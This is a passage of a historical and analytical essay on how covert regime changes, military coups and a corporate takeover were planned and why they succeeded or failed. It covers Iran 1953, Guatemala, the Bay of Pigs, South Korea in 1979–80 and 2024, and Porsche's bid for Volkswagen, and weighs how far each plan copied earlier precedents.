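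For the arrests, the planners wanted loyal units to seize the telephone exchange and army headquarters at night, which was standard practice in military coups. The Shah's father had come to power through a coup in 1921, when he commanded the Cossack Division. According to Corrigan in *The Battle for Iran*, another CIA history, the division was then the only effective unit in the army. Zahedi was in a much weaker position. When the CIA asked which troops he could count on, he claimed none of the five brigades in Tehran, and CIA officers had to find supporters in the garrison within a few weeks.

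### The failure of 15 August and the recovery

Just before midnight on 15 August 1953, Colonel Nematollah Nassiri of the Imperial Guard set out to deliver Mossadeq's dismissal order and arrest him. One of the officers in the plot had leaked it, and Mossadeq's chief of staff later said he had known the details since five that afternoon. Mossadeq's guards arrested Nassiri instead. Other soldiers seized the foreign minister, but the general who was to take over army headquarters saw tanks outside it and turned back. By morning most of the plotters were in custody or in hiding, and the Shah was on his way to Baghdad.

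Kermit Roosevelt, the CIA officer in charge in Tehran, still had the decrees and now tried to persuade Iranians that Zahedi was the lawful prime minister and that Mossadeq had staged the coup. The station copied the decree appointing Zahedi and arranged for two reporters from The New York Times to see the original. Two of its Iranian agents, out of touch with the Americans, invented an interview with Zahedi and had it printed. Real Tudeh crowds had already been pulling down statues of the Shah's father when, on the evening of 18 August, the same two agents sent out gangs who posed as Tudeh members and looted shops. Secret police forces had used such provocateurs since at least the nineteenth century, so this step has an *earlier parallel*.

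Officials in Washington gave up that day and sent Roosevelt a message to call off the operation. The next morning crowds gathered in the bazaar and marched north, led by weightlifters and acrobats from Tehran's exercise clubs. Koch credits the Rashidians with this idea. Some soldiers fired over the marchers' heads, and then others joined the march. Koch writes that the army had a long tradition of waiting to see who controlled the streets. By mid-afternoon the royalists held the radio station, and Zahedi, who had been hiding in a house that the CIA provided, set off for the station in a tank. A division that the CIA had summoned from Kermanshah, 400 miles away, arrived after the fighting was over.

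Filling the streets was *standard practice* in Tehran, as Mossadeq's supporters had shown the year before. The planners had meant the crowds and the army to act together from the start, but Roosevelt had to combine them again after the military plan collapsed. Koch calls the campaign that followed "effectively improvised". Wilber stresses its continuity with the plan, which had assumed that the army would follow the Shah if it had to choose between him and Mossadeq. If Wilber is right, the chain of steps broke, but the world model behind it was good enough for Roosevelt to devise another. However, Wilber was writing after the coup had succeeded, and on 18 August his own headquarters had not trusted the assumption about the army enough to carry on.

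### How much the CIA contributed

Scholars broadly agree on how the 1953 coup in Iran took place, according to *The Collapse Narrative* (2019), but they still argue about how much of it was the CIA's doing. In MERIP's *The CIA Looks Back at the 1953 Coup in Iran* (2000), Gasiorowski concludes from Wilber's history that the CIA planned and executed Mossadeq's overthrow, with some British help, and that there was no "national uprising" of the kind some Iranians describe. Darioush Bayandor, a former Iranian diplomat, argues that the CIA's operation failed midway and that Iranian officers opposed to Mossadeq stepped in and completed the coup, according to a review of his book in The Washington Times (2010).

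Both sides can find support in the CIA's own histories. Wilber wrote that nobody would ever know how much the agents' efforts caused the events of 19 August. The CIA helped start the demonstrations, but Koch thinks they grew by themselves and surprised even Roosevelt. People also celebrated in Khorramabad, a provincial town where the CIA had neither the money nor the agents to organise anything. But Koch points out that the Iranian plotters lost heart as soon as they heard of Nassiri's arrest, and he doubts any of them would have tried again without Roosevelt.

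The evidence for the CIA's part is therefore strongest for the three days when it kept the coup attempt going, and weaker for the day Mossadeq fell. This makes Iran weaker evidence that a few foreigners can overthrow a government. Roosevelt had a handful of officers and a modest budget, but he also had a reigning monarch's signature and an army willing to change sides.

### From Iran to Guatemala

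In September 1953 Roosevelt described the operation for two hours to President Eisenhower, the cabinet and the military chiefs. He said it had worked because the Iranian army and people supported it, and he warned them, "Now we'll think we can walk on water, everywhere." The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, was already considering a similar operation against Jacobo Arbenz, the elected president of Guatemala. Arbenz's land reform had angered the American-owned United Fruit Company, and his communist allies worried US officials. Roosevelt declined an offer to run the Guatemalan operation.

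The Guatemalan operation was copied from Iran in outline. Its planners again chose a successor in advance, spread propaganda against the government, and tried to persuade army officers to abandon it, while the United States denied any involvement. The idea of removing Arbenz did not come from Iran, since CIA officers were already working on schemes against him in 1952, before the coup in Iran. Iran seems to have influenced the decision to go ahead more than the details. Roosevelt's talk, given six months before Wilber wrote his history, also conveyed the Iranian experience earlier and more directly than any written account.

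Guatemala had no equivalent of the shah who could dismiss the president, so the CIA organised an invasion. It armed a few hundred exiles under Colonel Carlos Castillo Armas, and they crossed the border from Honduras in June 1954. Using exiles to attack a government from a neighbouring country was standard practice in Central America.

The main addition was a radio campaign. From 1 May, a station called the Voice of Liberation claimed to be broadcasting from a rebel camp in the Guatemalan jungle, though its transmitter was in Nicaragua. David Phillips, a CIA officer, ran it with a small group of Guatemalan exiles. During the invasion, it reported large rebel columns closing in on the capital, while CIA aircraft bombed and strafed a few targets. Phillips later recalled that when a Guatemalan air force officer defected, the exiles got him drunk, recorded him urging his colleagues to follow,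 and broadcast an edited version. Arbenz then grounded his air force.

Pretending to broadcast from inside the enemy's country and inventing troops both had parallels in the Second World War. British and American radio stations posed as German ones, and in 1944 the Allies invented a large army in south-east England and persuaded Germany that it was about to land near Calais. The CIA had many veterans of wartime intelligence, who very probably knew of both deceptions.

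The invasion went badly on the ground. About thirty government soldiers held off more than a hundred rebels at the town of Gualán, and police and armed dockworkers defeated another group at Puerto Barrios. History Cooperative describes Castillo Armas's army as stumbling through the country. But the officers Arbenz had sent to destroy it would not fight, and he resigned on 27 June.

The radio station probably helped to frighten civilians and isolate Arbenz. It is less likely to have fooled his officers, who could see how few rebels there were. The officers seem to have feared that the United States would invade if they defeated the rebels, and Washington had given them good reason to fear this by openly pressing other American states into an anticommunist resolution aimed at Guatemala. Saying that "a few hundred men and a radio station overthrew a government" therefore leaves out the threat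 of US invasion, which made the bluff credible.

The CIA's leaders made the operation sound better than it was. When Eisenhower asked how many men Castillo Armas had lost, a CIA officer told him one, though the agency's records showed more than forty. In 1992, about three decades after the failure in Cuba, the CIA hired the historian Nick Cullather to write a full account, which later appeared as *Secret History* (Cullather and Gleijeses 1999). According to the synopsis on AbeBooks, the CIA intended it as a training manual for covert operators.

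### Cuba in 1961

Eisenhower approved a plan against Fidel Castro's government in Cuba in March 1960. Allen Dulles was still director of the CIA. Richard Bissell, who had helped Dulles with Guatemala, now ran covert operations. His deputy, Tracy Barnes, and the head of the Cuban task force, Jacob Esterline, had also worked on Guatemala. Phillips again took charge of the radio propaganda, and Howard Hunt again dealt with exile politicians.

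The CIA first meant to land small groups of guerrillas, but in late 1960 its planners switched to an invasion. Cuban exiles would take a beachhead under cover of air attacks, and a radio station would encourage the population to revolt. The invasion might look like the start of something much larger, and support for the government might collapse. The overlap in people and methods is more than enough to label this *copied*. Koch cites Dulles's biographer, Peter Grose, who thinks Dulles reasoned directly from Guatemala to Cuba. Luck had rescued the earlier operations, and Grose believes Dulles and his colleagues came to expect that "something would turn up". Reusing the plan for that reason was much closer to learned habit than to counterfactual simulation.

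Castro had also learned from Guatemala, partly through Ernesto "Che" Guevara. Guevara, a young Argentine doctor, was living in Guatemala City when Arbenz fell, and took refuge in the Argentine embassy. He concluded that Arbenz could have armed the people but had not. After Castro's guerrillas took power in 1959, they disbanded the old army, and Guevara supervised trials and executions of its officers at a fortress in Havana. Castro built a new army around his own fighters and armed a militia of perhaps 200,000. The CIA was trying to repeat its success in Guatemala, which had depended on professional officers deserting their president. Castro's government had removed such officers for that very reason.

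About 1,400 exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs on 17 April 1961. An air raid two days earlier had warned Castro, whose security forces detained tens of thousands of suspected opponents. The raid had also failed to destroy all his aircraft, and those that survived sank two of the invaders' supply ships. The exiles fought hard but ran out of ammunition, and the last of them on the beaches surrendered on 19 April. The GW Hatchet's *Gelman houses last surviving copy of Bay of Pigs document* (1998) gives the losses as 114 dead and 1,200 captured.

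Many CIA officers and Cuban exiles blamed President John F. Kennedy, who had cancelled a second air strike on the eve of the landing. The CIA's inspector general blamed the agency in *Inspector General's Survey of the Cuban Operation* (Kirkpatrick, 1961), which examined its planning, staffing, intelligence and security. He found that the agency's leaders had failed to tell Kennedy in time "that success had become dubious", as Deseret News' *Secret document blames CIA for Bay of Pigs* reports. According to Scout Archives' *The Inspector General's Survey of the Cuban Operation and Associated Documents*, he criticised the agency for treating the exile leaders as "puppets".

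Bissell's *An Analysis of the Cuban Operation* put much more weight on decisions in Washington, above all the limits on air attacks. A CIA historian later called Kirkpatrick's report a thinly veiled attempt to put all the blame on Bissell. Kirkpatrick and his staff had interviewed about 125 people from the CIA, but he deliberately did not judge officials outside the agency, so his report cannot settle whether Kennedy's decision determined the outcome.

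A second strike might have saved the ships and prolonged the fighting, but it probably would not have won the war, because 1,400 men could not defeat Castro's forces unless many of his troops changed sides or stayed out of the fight. The armies in Iran and Guatemala had done so. Nobody had arranged this in Cuba, and Castro had spent two years making it unlikely.

The CIA's own analysts might have pointed this out, but Dulles and Bissell kept them out of the planning. Dulles had done much the same in 1953. Analysts who did not know of Roosevelt's efforts predicted, two days before Mossadeq fell, that he would stay in control. That mistake may have made analysts easier to ignore later.

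### How often covert regime change worked

Iran, Guatemala and Cuba are the famous cases, but the political scientist Lindsay O'Rourke compiled a much fuller list of American attempts to overthrow foreign governments during the Cold War for her book *Covert Regime Change*. The methods included assassinating a leader, sponsoring a coup and secretly aiding dissidents. War on the Rocks (2019) reports that she found 64 covert attempts between 1947 and 1989. About 25 of them, or 39 per cent, succeeded, according to SoBrief's summary of the book. Overt attempts succeeded 66 per cent of the time, but there were only six of them.

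In O'Rourke's data, an attempt counts as a success if it replaced the target with a government that the United States backed, even if that government didn't last or serve American interests. Iran is therefore a success, even though opponents of the Shah who were hostile to the United States overthrew him and took power in the 1979 revolution.

The method made a large difference. In an earlier count, which included 66 covert operations, O'Rourke found that 9 of the 14 coups the United States sponsored brought its candidate to power, while support for armed dissidents succeeded in only 5 of 36 cases. The Iranian operation was a coup, and the Cuban one relied on armed dissidents. Guatemala combined the two, which made the distinction harder to see. An official who remembered only that the CIA had overthrown two governments could easily have missed it.

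Even the 39 per cent success rate may overstate how well the method works, because the United States could choose its targets, and SoBrief notes that the easiest successes were against weak states such as Guatemala. But the rate is high enough to show that such plans were not hopeless. These operations give little support to *Premise 3* of the sceptic's argument, since nearly all their steps had precedents and the CIA had first-hand experience of many of them. Yet the CIA still failed more often than it succeeded, despite that experience, a large budget and the backing of a superpower.

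*The Coordination Tradeoff* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, argues that how government agencies planned these operations together helps explain why so many failed. In Iran, Roosevelt sent Washington very few cables in the critical days of August 1953, and later joked that he had done so on purpose. For the 1961 invasion of Cuba, the White House and the State Department had the landing site moved and the air attacks reduced. The contrast fits this argument, but Roosevelt also had a much more promising army to work with.

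A 1957 coup attempt in Syria is a closer match for Iran. Howard Stone, a CIA officer who had worked on the Iranian coup, tried to bribe Syrian army officers to overthrow their government. Several of them went to the head of Syrian intelligence, handed over the money and named Stone, and Syria expelled him. Stone knew the steps from experience and had the money, but he had nothing like the decree from Iran's own head of state that the CIA could show officers in Tehran.

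## Military seizures of power in South Korea, 1979 to 1980 and 2024

In Tehran in 1953 and Damascus in 1957, the outcome depended on whether army officers would abandon their government. Writers on coups have argued for almost a century about how far good technique can get officers to do that.

The Italian journalist Curzio Malaparte argued in *Technique du coup d'état* (1931) that the Bolsheviks won in Petrograd in October 1917 because Leon Trotsky sent a small group of trained men to occupy the city's telephone exchange, power stations and railway stations. He thought the same method would work in any modern state, whatever its politics. Trotsky ridiculed this in a lecture in Copenhagen in 1932. He had written in 1924 that the outcome was at least three-quarters settled once the Bolsheviks had stopped the government from moving the Petrograd garrison out of the city and had put their own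 commissars into its units. By that account, a few men could occupy the buildings because the soldiers who might have stopped them had already changed sides.

Edward Luttwak took a position between the two in *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* (1968). He broke the coup into standard parts, but he first described the countries where they could work. Such a country had to have a real political centre and be largely free of foreign control, and only a small part of its population could be active in politics. The written record has therefore long contained a general description of the chain of steps in a coup, as well as hundreds of examples.

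### A coup as a coordination game

Luttwak emphasised secrecy, speed and tactical skill. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) treats him as the leading proponent of the view that a coup is like a battle, which the more competent side wins. A rival view compares a coup to an election among officers, which the more popular side wins. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh rejected both views and argued that a coup is a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first*).

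Singh used the battle of the sexes, a standard game theory example in which two people want different things but would both rather agree than not. Suppose two commanders, A and B, must each choose a side without knowing what the other will do. A prefers the plotters and B prefers the government, but neither wants their units to fight each other. The first number in each cell of the table is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B.

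| | B backs the coup | B backs the government |
|---|---|---|
| A backs the coup | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A backs the government | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If both back the coup, neither gains by switching alone, since that would lower his payoff to 0. The same is true if both back the government. These are the two stable outcomes, and the commanders' preferences don't determine which one they reach. (In a third equilibrium both choose at random, but any small shift in expectations tips them towards one of the other two.)

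A and B each decide based on what they expect the other to do. If A thinks B will join the coup with probability *p*, joining is worth 2*p* to A and staying loyal is worth 1 − *p*, so A joins when *p* is above one-third. The same calculation for B gives a threshold of two-thirds. B will therefore help overthrow a government he prefers if he is confident enough that A will join the coup, and A will defend a government he dislikes if he thinks B will defend it.

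This explains why plotters care so much about broadcasting stations. An officer who hears on the radio that the army has taken over knows that his colleagues have heard it too, so even a false announcement can become true. Singh gives Moscow in August 1991 as an example of the reverse. The plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who opposed them, but Yeltsin's side persuaded people that the army was deserting the plotters. The plotters then doubted that their troops would obey and called off the attack on the Russian parliament.

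Singh's main evidence is about 300 hours of interviews with people who took part in ten coup attempts in Ghana. In the Democracy Paradox interview *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), he said officers had told him they backed the side that seemed to be winning, even when they preferred the other, because they feared a civil war. Officers have reason to say this afterwards, since it sounds better than ambition or cowardice. Orbach also objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and that the theory understates ideology. In Japan in February 1936, some senior officers were ready to support a rebellion until the emperor ordered them to crush it. Another review, The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, notes that a 1967 attempt in Ghana, which Singh uses to show the power of messages, collapsed when loyal officers arrested the plotters.

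The Turkish coups offer a better test, because several groups of officers tried much the same thing. Esen's *Civil Military Relations in Turkey* quotes Singh as writing that the 1960 coup "provided a template" for later plotters. Middle-ranking officers started that coup and recruited four generals shortly before acting. Colonel Talat Aydemir tried again in February 1962 with the support of crucial units in the capital, but the chief of the general staff and most of the armed forces opposed him, and he gave up rather than start a civil war. He tried once more in 1963, with less support, and was executed. Aydemir knew the steps, but he could not make other officers expect him to win. Aslan (2020), in *What makes coups outside the chain of command in Turkey succeed*, compares the 1960 coup with these two failures and the one in 2016, and finds that they support the coordination theory.

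### How often coups succeed

Singh counted 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, of which just over half (238) succeeded. *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup* (Hale, 2018) gives Singh's success rates by the plotters' rank as almost 70 per cent for generals, just over 40 per cent for majors and colonels, and under 30 per cent for junior officers and enlisted men. Generals have more influence over what everyone else believes, whereas majors and colonels directly command the fighting units and should do best if coups were battles.

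*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) sorts 477 coup attempts by whether the officers behind them already belonged to the political elite, instead of by their rank. For example, it counts Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt as an outsider in his 1952 coup and an insider in his 1954 coup, though he was a colonel both times. Insiders succeeded 76.4 per cent of the time and outsiders 29 per cent.

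Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne compiled the most widely used list of coup attempts. When the draft study *coups and regimes* consulted it in October 2024, it contained 491 attempts since 1950, of which 245 (49.9 per cent) had succeeded. Success rates vary widely between countries. Syria had 8 successes in 12 attempts, and Venezuela had none in 13.

Singh thinks a country's own history influences whether a coup succeeds, because officers who remember a successful coup expect the next one to succeed and join it. If he is right, a precedent both teaches plotters what to do and helps persuade the people whose support they need. But a weak government or a divided army can also last for decades, and would produce the same pattern of repeated success even if officers' memories had no effect.

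Most recent coups have been in Africa. allAfrica's *Mali* (2026) lists seizures of power since 2020 in Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso (twice), Niger and Gabon, and finds the same justification in every announcement: corruption has hollowed out the state, the civilians have lost their legitimacy, and the army must restore what they destroyed. Soldiers also took power in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau in late 2025, and tried and failed to do so in Benin that December. On 29 August 2026, soldiers fought forces loyal to Niger's military government in the capital for several hours. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) describes this as an apparent attempt to seize power. The government said it had regained control.

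In *The Myth of the Coup Contagion*, Singh found no evidence that coups were spreading from one country to another, even though this looks like imitation. He thinks several countries that were already prone to coups happened to have them in the same period. Similar speeches are also weak evidence of copying, because coup leaders have routinely justified coups this way for decades.

A coup success rate of one-half doesn't mean that a plotter picked at random would have an even chance, because the data leave out officers who judged their chances hopeless and never tried. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) models plotters as waiting until their prospects justify the risk of execution. In that model, the success rate reflects how much risk plotters will accept and is weak evidence about the governments they attack.

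The figures also leave out most self-coups, because coup researchers generally count only attempts to remove the person in charge. Powell and Thyne (2011) include attempts by any elite within the state apparatus, but a president who seizes unlawful powers is not trying to remove the person in charge. The two South Korean cases below therefore have no reliable base rate. Even the first fits the definition awkwardly, since the president stayed in office for eight months after the mutiny that took away his power.

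### Chun Doo-hwan, 1979 and 1980

On 26 October 1979 the head of South Korea's intelligence agency shot dead Park Chung-hee, who had ruled the country for eighteen years. The prime minister, Choi Kyu-hah, became acting president, and the army chief of staff, General Jeong Seung-hwa, took charge of martial law. Major General Chun Doo-hwan, who commanded military counter-intelligence, led the investigation into the murder.

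On the evening of 12 December Chun's men arrested Jeong, his superior, on suspicion of complicity. They acted without the president's approval, which Chun spent much of the night trying to get. Chun belonged to Hanahoe, a secret society of officers who had graduated from the military academy, and its members commanded important units in and around Seoul. Chun's friend and classmate Roh Tae-woo withdrew troops of his division from near the North Korean border without asking the American general who headed the joint command.

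Generals loyal to Jeong tried to resist, but found that many of their subordinates sided with Chun. One brigade set out to defend army headquarters but turned back after the two sides agreed to withdraw their forces to avoid bloodshed. Chun's troops kept advancing and took the headquarters and the defence ministry. Choi approved Jeong's arrest early the next morning.

The night fits Singh's theory well, although broadcasts played no part. Chun's network served the same purpose, because its members could telephone each other to learn who was joining. The loyal generals had no similar way to find out, and they gave up the one unit that might have changed the result because they feared fighting other South Koreans.

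Chun then waited five months. On 17 May 1980 the cabinet met for a few minutes, with armed soldiers lining the corridors, and extended martial law to the whole country. A decree banned political activity and closed the universities. Soldiers arrested leading politicians, including the opposition leader Kim Dae-jung. They also occupied the National Assembly, which was due to meet on 20 May and was expected to call for an end to martial law, and kept members out when they arrived. In the south-western city of Gwangju, paratroopers attacked demonstrators and residents drove the army out. The army retook the city on 27 May. By the official count about 200 people died. Choi resigned in August, and an electoral college that Park had created made Chun president.

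Chun had seen most of this before. In May 1961 Park, then a major general, took Seoul with about 3,500 soldiers, announced the coup on the radio, declared martial law, dissolved the assembly and banned political activity. Chun, then a captain, helped organise a march of military academy cadets through Seoul in support of the coup, and afterwards worked in Park's office. That July Park's junta arrested its own nominal head, the army chief of staff. In October 1972 Park, by then an elected president, carried out a self-coup. He again declared martial law, dissolved the assembly and banned political activity, then brought in a constitution that let him rule for as long as he liked.

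By 1980, martial law, a ban on politics and the closure of the assembly were *standard practice* for anyone seizing power in South Korea. The 1979 arrest of the army's commander has an *earlier parallel* in 1961. Chun must have known about the earlier arrest, but no document shows that he was thinking of it in 1979. The 1979 arrest is *new* if the description includes its grounds, a murder inquiry.

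### Yoon Suk Yeol, 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol had been in conflict with an opposition majority in the assembly since he took office in 2022. He declared martial law on live television at 10:23 p.m. on 3 December 2024 (Lee, 2024, *Yoon's Failed Political Coup and South Korea's Mounting Crisis*). It was the country's first such declaration in 45 years, and Yoon justified it by the need to eradicate "anti-state forces" (Diritti Comparati, *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea*). A proclamation banned the activities of parties and the assembly.

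Elite units set out to occupy the assembly and other institutions, partly why GIGA (2025), a German research institute, classes the episode as a self-coup. The Constitutional Court later found that commanders had tried to trace leading politicians in order to arrest them if necessary. This task was given to the counter-intelligence command, the successor to the command Chun had led.

Under the constitution, a majority of the assembly's members can require the president to lift martial law. Members hurried to the building, climbed its fences and slipped past soldiers. The Politic's *A Six-Hour Coup* reports that members voted 190 to 0 at about 1 a.m. to end martial law, and 18 of the 190 were from Yoon's own party. The soldiers began to withdraw, and at 4:30 a.m. Yoon announced that he would comply.

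The evidence that the proclamation drew on earlier ones is unusually good. Yoon's lawyers told the Constitutional Court that the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, had mistakenly copied the ban on the assembly from an old decree, written when presidents could still dissolve the assembly. Kim's lawyers denied that it was a mistake, but nobody seems to have disputed that he worked from earlier decrees. The step was therefore *copied* from a written text. If Yoon's lawyers were right, it was also a clear case of learned habit, because Kim reproduced an earlier measure without asking whether it still suited the constitution. However, they had an obvious motive for saying so, since the ban was among the most damaging evidence against their client.

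### Why the same steps failed

In both May 1980 and December 2024, the steps were to declare martial law, ban political activity, send troops to the assembly and order arrests. That list leaves out what Chun had done before May 1980. The mutiny of December 1979 had settled who controlled the army, and he had spent the following months putting his allies in the top commands. By the time the troops reached the assembly, no officer had much reason to wonder which side would win.

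Yoon attempted the second half of Chun's chain without the first. He had allies in important posts, including Kim and the head of counter-intelligence, who had both attended his high school. Several senior commanders also sent troops when ordered. But he had no equivalent of Hanahoe among the colonels and majors below them, many of whom learned of martial law from television.

The opposition also learned from Yoon's announcement where to go. Singh's theory gives a broadcast great importance because it assumes that the plotters control what people hear next, which Yoon never did. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, streamed his journey to the assembly and asked citizens to join him there, and television showed members getting in and soldiers hesitating. Orbach had made a similar point about the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, in which the plotters seized a television station but President Erdoğan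 reached the nation through a mobile phone. He concluded that nobody can create a fait accompli with a single broadcast in a country with so many channels.

In terms of the payoff table, every picture of a soldier standing aside made officers think it less likely that others would carry out the plan. The unanimous vote made it seem even less likely, and because everyone saw the vote at once, each officer knew the others had seen it too. The vote also gave officers a lawful reason to stop. In 1980 Chun's troops had prevented such a vote by keeping members out of the National Assembly building.

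There is good evidence that officers were reluctant even before the vote. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, of the command that defends the capital, told the Constitutional Court that he was ordered to bring members out of the assembly building, and that he told the troops following him not to cross a bridge leading to it. Yoon denied wanting anyone removed, but the court believed the officers. It concluded that the assembly was able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

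Many South Koreans credit the memory of 1980 with getting the country safely through December 2024. Park Chan-dae, the opposition's floor leader, said so in the assembly, according to *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration*. This fits poorly with Singh's own findings. In an article for Good Authority, he argued that public opinion has no effect on whether coups succeed, because coups are usually over before civilians can mobilise, and soldiers mostly ignore civilians. His evidence on opinion is indirect, though, because he had no polls for most countries and used economic growth and regime type instead.

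The two views are compatible if the memory influenced the soldiers. In 1997 South Korea's Supreme Court upheld sentences of life for Chun and seventeen years for Roh, for mutiny and insurrection, although both had gone on to be president. An officer in 2024 could therefore expect punishment for joining a coup even if it succeeded. Suppose this prospect lowers the payoff of backing the coup by *c*, so that B gets 1 − *c* when both commanders back it. If *c* is greater than 1, B does better to refuse even if he is certain that A will join. A can work this out and stays loyal too, so the only stable outcome is that both stay loyal.

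It is much less certain that the officers reasoned this way. The testimony shows that they held back, but they could have done so because the orders were confused, they were being filmed, or they thought the orders were wrong. Fear of prosecution is also a limited deterrent, since Chun and Roh were pardoned and released at the end of 1997 after about two years in custody.

Observers also disagree about how close Yoon came. The political scientist Dongwon Lee, cited in The Politic, thinks a successful self-coup is effectively impossible in today's South Korea. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* argues that the attempt looked clumsy at first, but that later details showed democracy had barely survived. The second view seems better supported. The vote needed 151 members, and 190 were there. If the troops had arrived sooner, or a few more officers had obeyed, the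 assembly might not have been able to vote that night. A coordination game can be very sensitive to such accidents, so the fact that the attempt collapsed quickly is poor evidence that it was hopeless from the start.

### The court rulings on Yoon

The assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December 2024, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025. The court held that his decree had no legal grounds and that he had not followed the required procedures.

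In February 2026 a district court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. His appeal was still pending in late November, according to The Korea Times' *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026).

In July 2026, the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for Yoon in the first of his criminal cases to reach it. According to Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, he had violated cabinet members' right to deliberate before he declared martial law, falsified the official proclamation to hide this and later destroyed it, and used the presidential security service to resist arrest. On the night of the declaration, he called eleven cabinet members to his office, and several of them testified that he merely informed them of his decision. He called nine others too late or not at all.

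Yoon's acquittal, which became final on 26 November, concerned the same cabinet meeting. Prosecutors said he had lied when he claimed to have planned it from the start. They said he first called in six members, and summoned more only when the prime minister suggested making up a quorum. The Supreme Court found that suspicion was not enough to convict him. Chun's cabinet meeting of May 1980 was equally a formality, but Chun had made sure of it in advance.

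## Porsche's attempt to take over Volkswagen, 2005 to 2009

Between 2005 and 2009 the sports-car maker Porsche tried to gain control of Volkswagen (VW), one of the world's largest car manufacturers. Control depended on votes at shareholders' meetings, so we can measure precisely how close Porsche came. Prosecutors later searched the company's records, and *Market Efficiency and Limits to Arbitrage* (Allen, Haas and colleagues, 2020) uses the court files to reconstruct positions that Porsche had kept secret.

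According to those files, leading members of the Porsche and Piëch families, who owned all of Porsche's voting shares, met in secret in July 2005 and authorised the company to acquire 80 per cent of VW's voting shares. Porsche's owners set their final goal before the company announced any stake in VW, whereas Clive had planned only a step or two ahead in Bengal.

### Hostile bids and the defences against them

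A stake is the part of a company's shares that one investor holds. A takeover is hostile if the buyer seeks a controlling stake without the target's directors agreeing to it, usually by making an offer directly to shareholders. Charles Clore bought the British shoe company J. Sears this way in 1953. Respectable banks disapproved of such bids until 1974, when Morgan Stanley helped the mining company International Nickel make one for ESB, an American battery maker. Other leading banks soon offered the same service, and by the 1980s hostile bids were routine in the United States.

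Takeover defences also spread. Early bidders relied on surprise, so a US law of 1968 made investors disclose large stakes, and other countries adopted similar rules. In 1982 the lawyer Martin Lipton devised the poison pill, which lets every shareholder except the bidder buy new shares cheaply once the bidder's stake passes a set limit. This shrinks the bidder's share of the votes and can make the takeover prohibitively expensive. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the pill in 1985, and by 1990 more than half of the largest American companies had one. The sociologist Gerald Davis found that a company was more likely to adopt a pill if it shared a director with a company that already had one, so personal contact probably helped to spread it.

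Buying control of a company against its management's wishes was therefore *standard practice* by 2005, though still uncommon in Germany. VW had an unusual defence. Under the law that privatised it in 1960, major decisions needed more than 80 per cent of the votes. The state of Lower Saxony held about 20 per cent, so it could block them.

### Shares, options and denials

Porsche began openly, announcing in October 2005 that it would soon own 18.53 per cent of VW and become its largest shareholder, according to DW's *Porsche Becomes VW's Major Shareholder* (2005). Building a stake gradually was also *standard practice*. VW's managers had some reason to welcome Porsche's investment, since a large German shareholder made a foreign takeover less likely.

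Porsche also bought and sold cash-settled options, contracts that pay out money and never shares. A call option pays its buyer the amount by which the share price exceeds an agreed price, called the strike. A put option pays the amount by which the share price falls below the strike. Porsche bought calls and sold an equal number of puts at the same strike. If *S* is the share price and *K* the strike, Porsche's result per share was

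max(*S* − *K*, 0) − max(*K* − *S*, 0) = *S* − *K*

This is what Porsche would have gained or lost by buying the share at the strike price *K*. With a strike price of €100 and a share price of €250, Porsche would receive €150 and could then buy a share for €250, at a net cost of €100. If the share price fell to €60, Porsche would have to pay €40.

The other party to these contracts was Maple Bank, the German branch of a Canadian group. As Allen and colleagues explain, Maple protected itself by buying VW shares, then exchanged them with other banks for options and futures. No bank's holding was large enough to require disclosure. Many lawyers believed that Porsche did not have to disclose cash-settled options either. Porsche had said in 2005 that it was hedging against a rise in VW's price, but investors did not know how large the hedge had become.

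To raise cash, Porsche sold more puts, on another 20 per cent of VW's voting shares. This step had an *earlier parallel* that also showed its danger. American technology companies such as Dell sold puts on their own shares in the 1990s and lost heavily when prices fell.

In March 2007 Porsche decided to raise its stake in Volkswagen above 30 per cent, which under German law required it to make an offer to all the other shareholders. It offered €100.92 a share, the lowest price allowed. DW reported that a spokesman told the press, "We do not by any means intend to take over." Very few shareholders accepted the offer, according to the European Commission (2008), and Porsche could then keep buying shares without making another. A minimum offer was standard practice for a buyer who wanted to cross the threshold without buying out all the other shareholders.

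A year later Porsche's supervisory board approved a stake of more than 50 per cent, and newspapers reported that the real aim was 75. The company, now a holding company called Porsche SE, replied in *Porsche denies speculations about increasing its stake in VW to 75 percent* (2008) that Lower Saxony owned over 20 per cent and that the chance of finding enough shares among the rest was "very small indeed". Porsche's shares and options already came to more than 61 per cent of VW. Denials of this kind were standard practice. In 1988 the US Supreme Court had ruled in a case about a company that denied merger talks three times while holding them. Porsche's denial was unusual because its reasoning about the shortage of shares was correct, and short sellers would have benefited from taking it seriously.

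### Earlier hidden stakes

In 1991 the German steelmaker Krupp revealed that it had quietly bought ordinary shares amounting to 24.9 per cent of its rival Hoesch, just below the level at which it had to disclose the stake. Later, buyers built hidden stakes using derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else.

The clearest early case is from New Zealand, where the American hedge fund Perry Corporation sold most of its shares in a company called Rubicon to two banks in 2001. It also signed swaps with the banks, contracts that gave it the gains and losses on the same shares. Perry then announced that it no longer had a stake large enough to disclose. In 2002 it ended the swaps, bought the shares back from the banks, and held 16 per cent in time to vote at a shareholders' meeting. A court ruled against Perry, but an appeal court reversed the decision.

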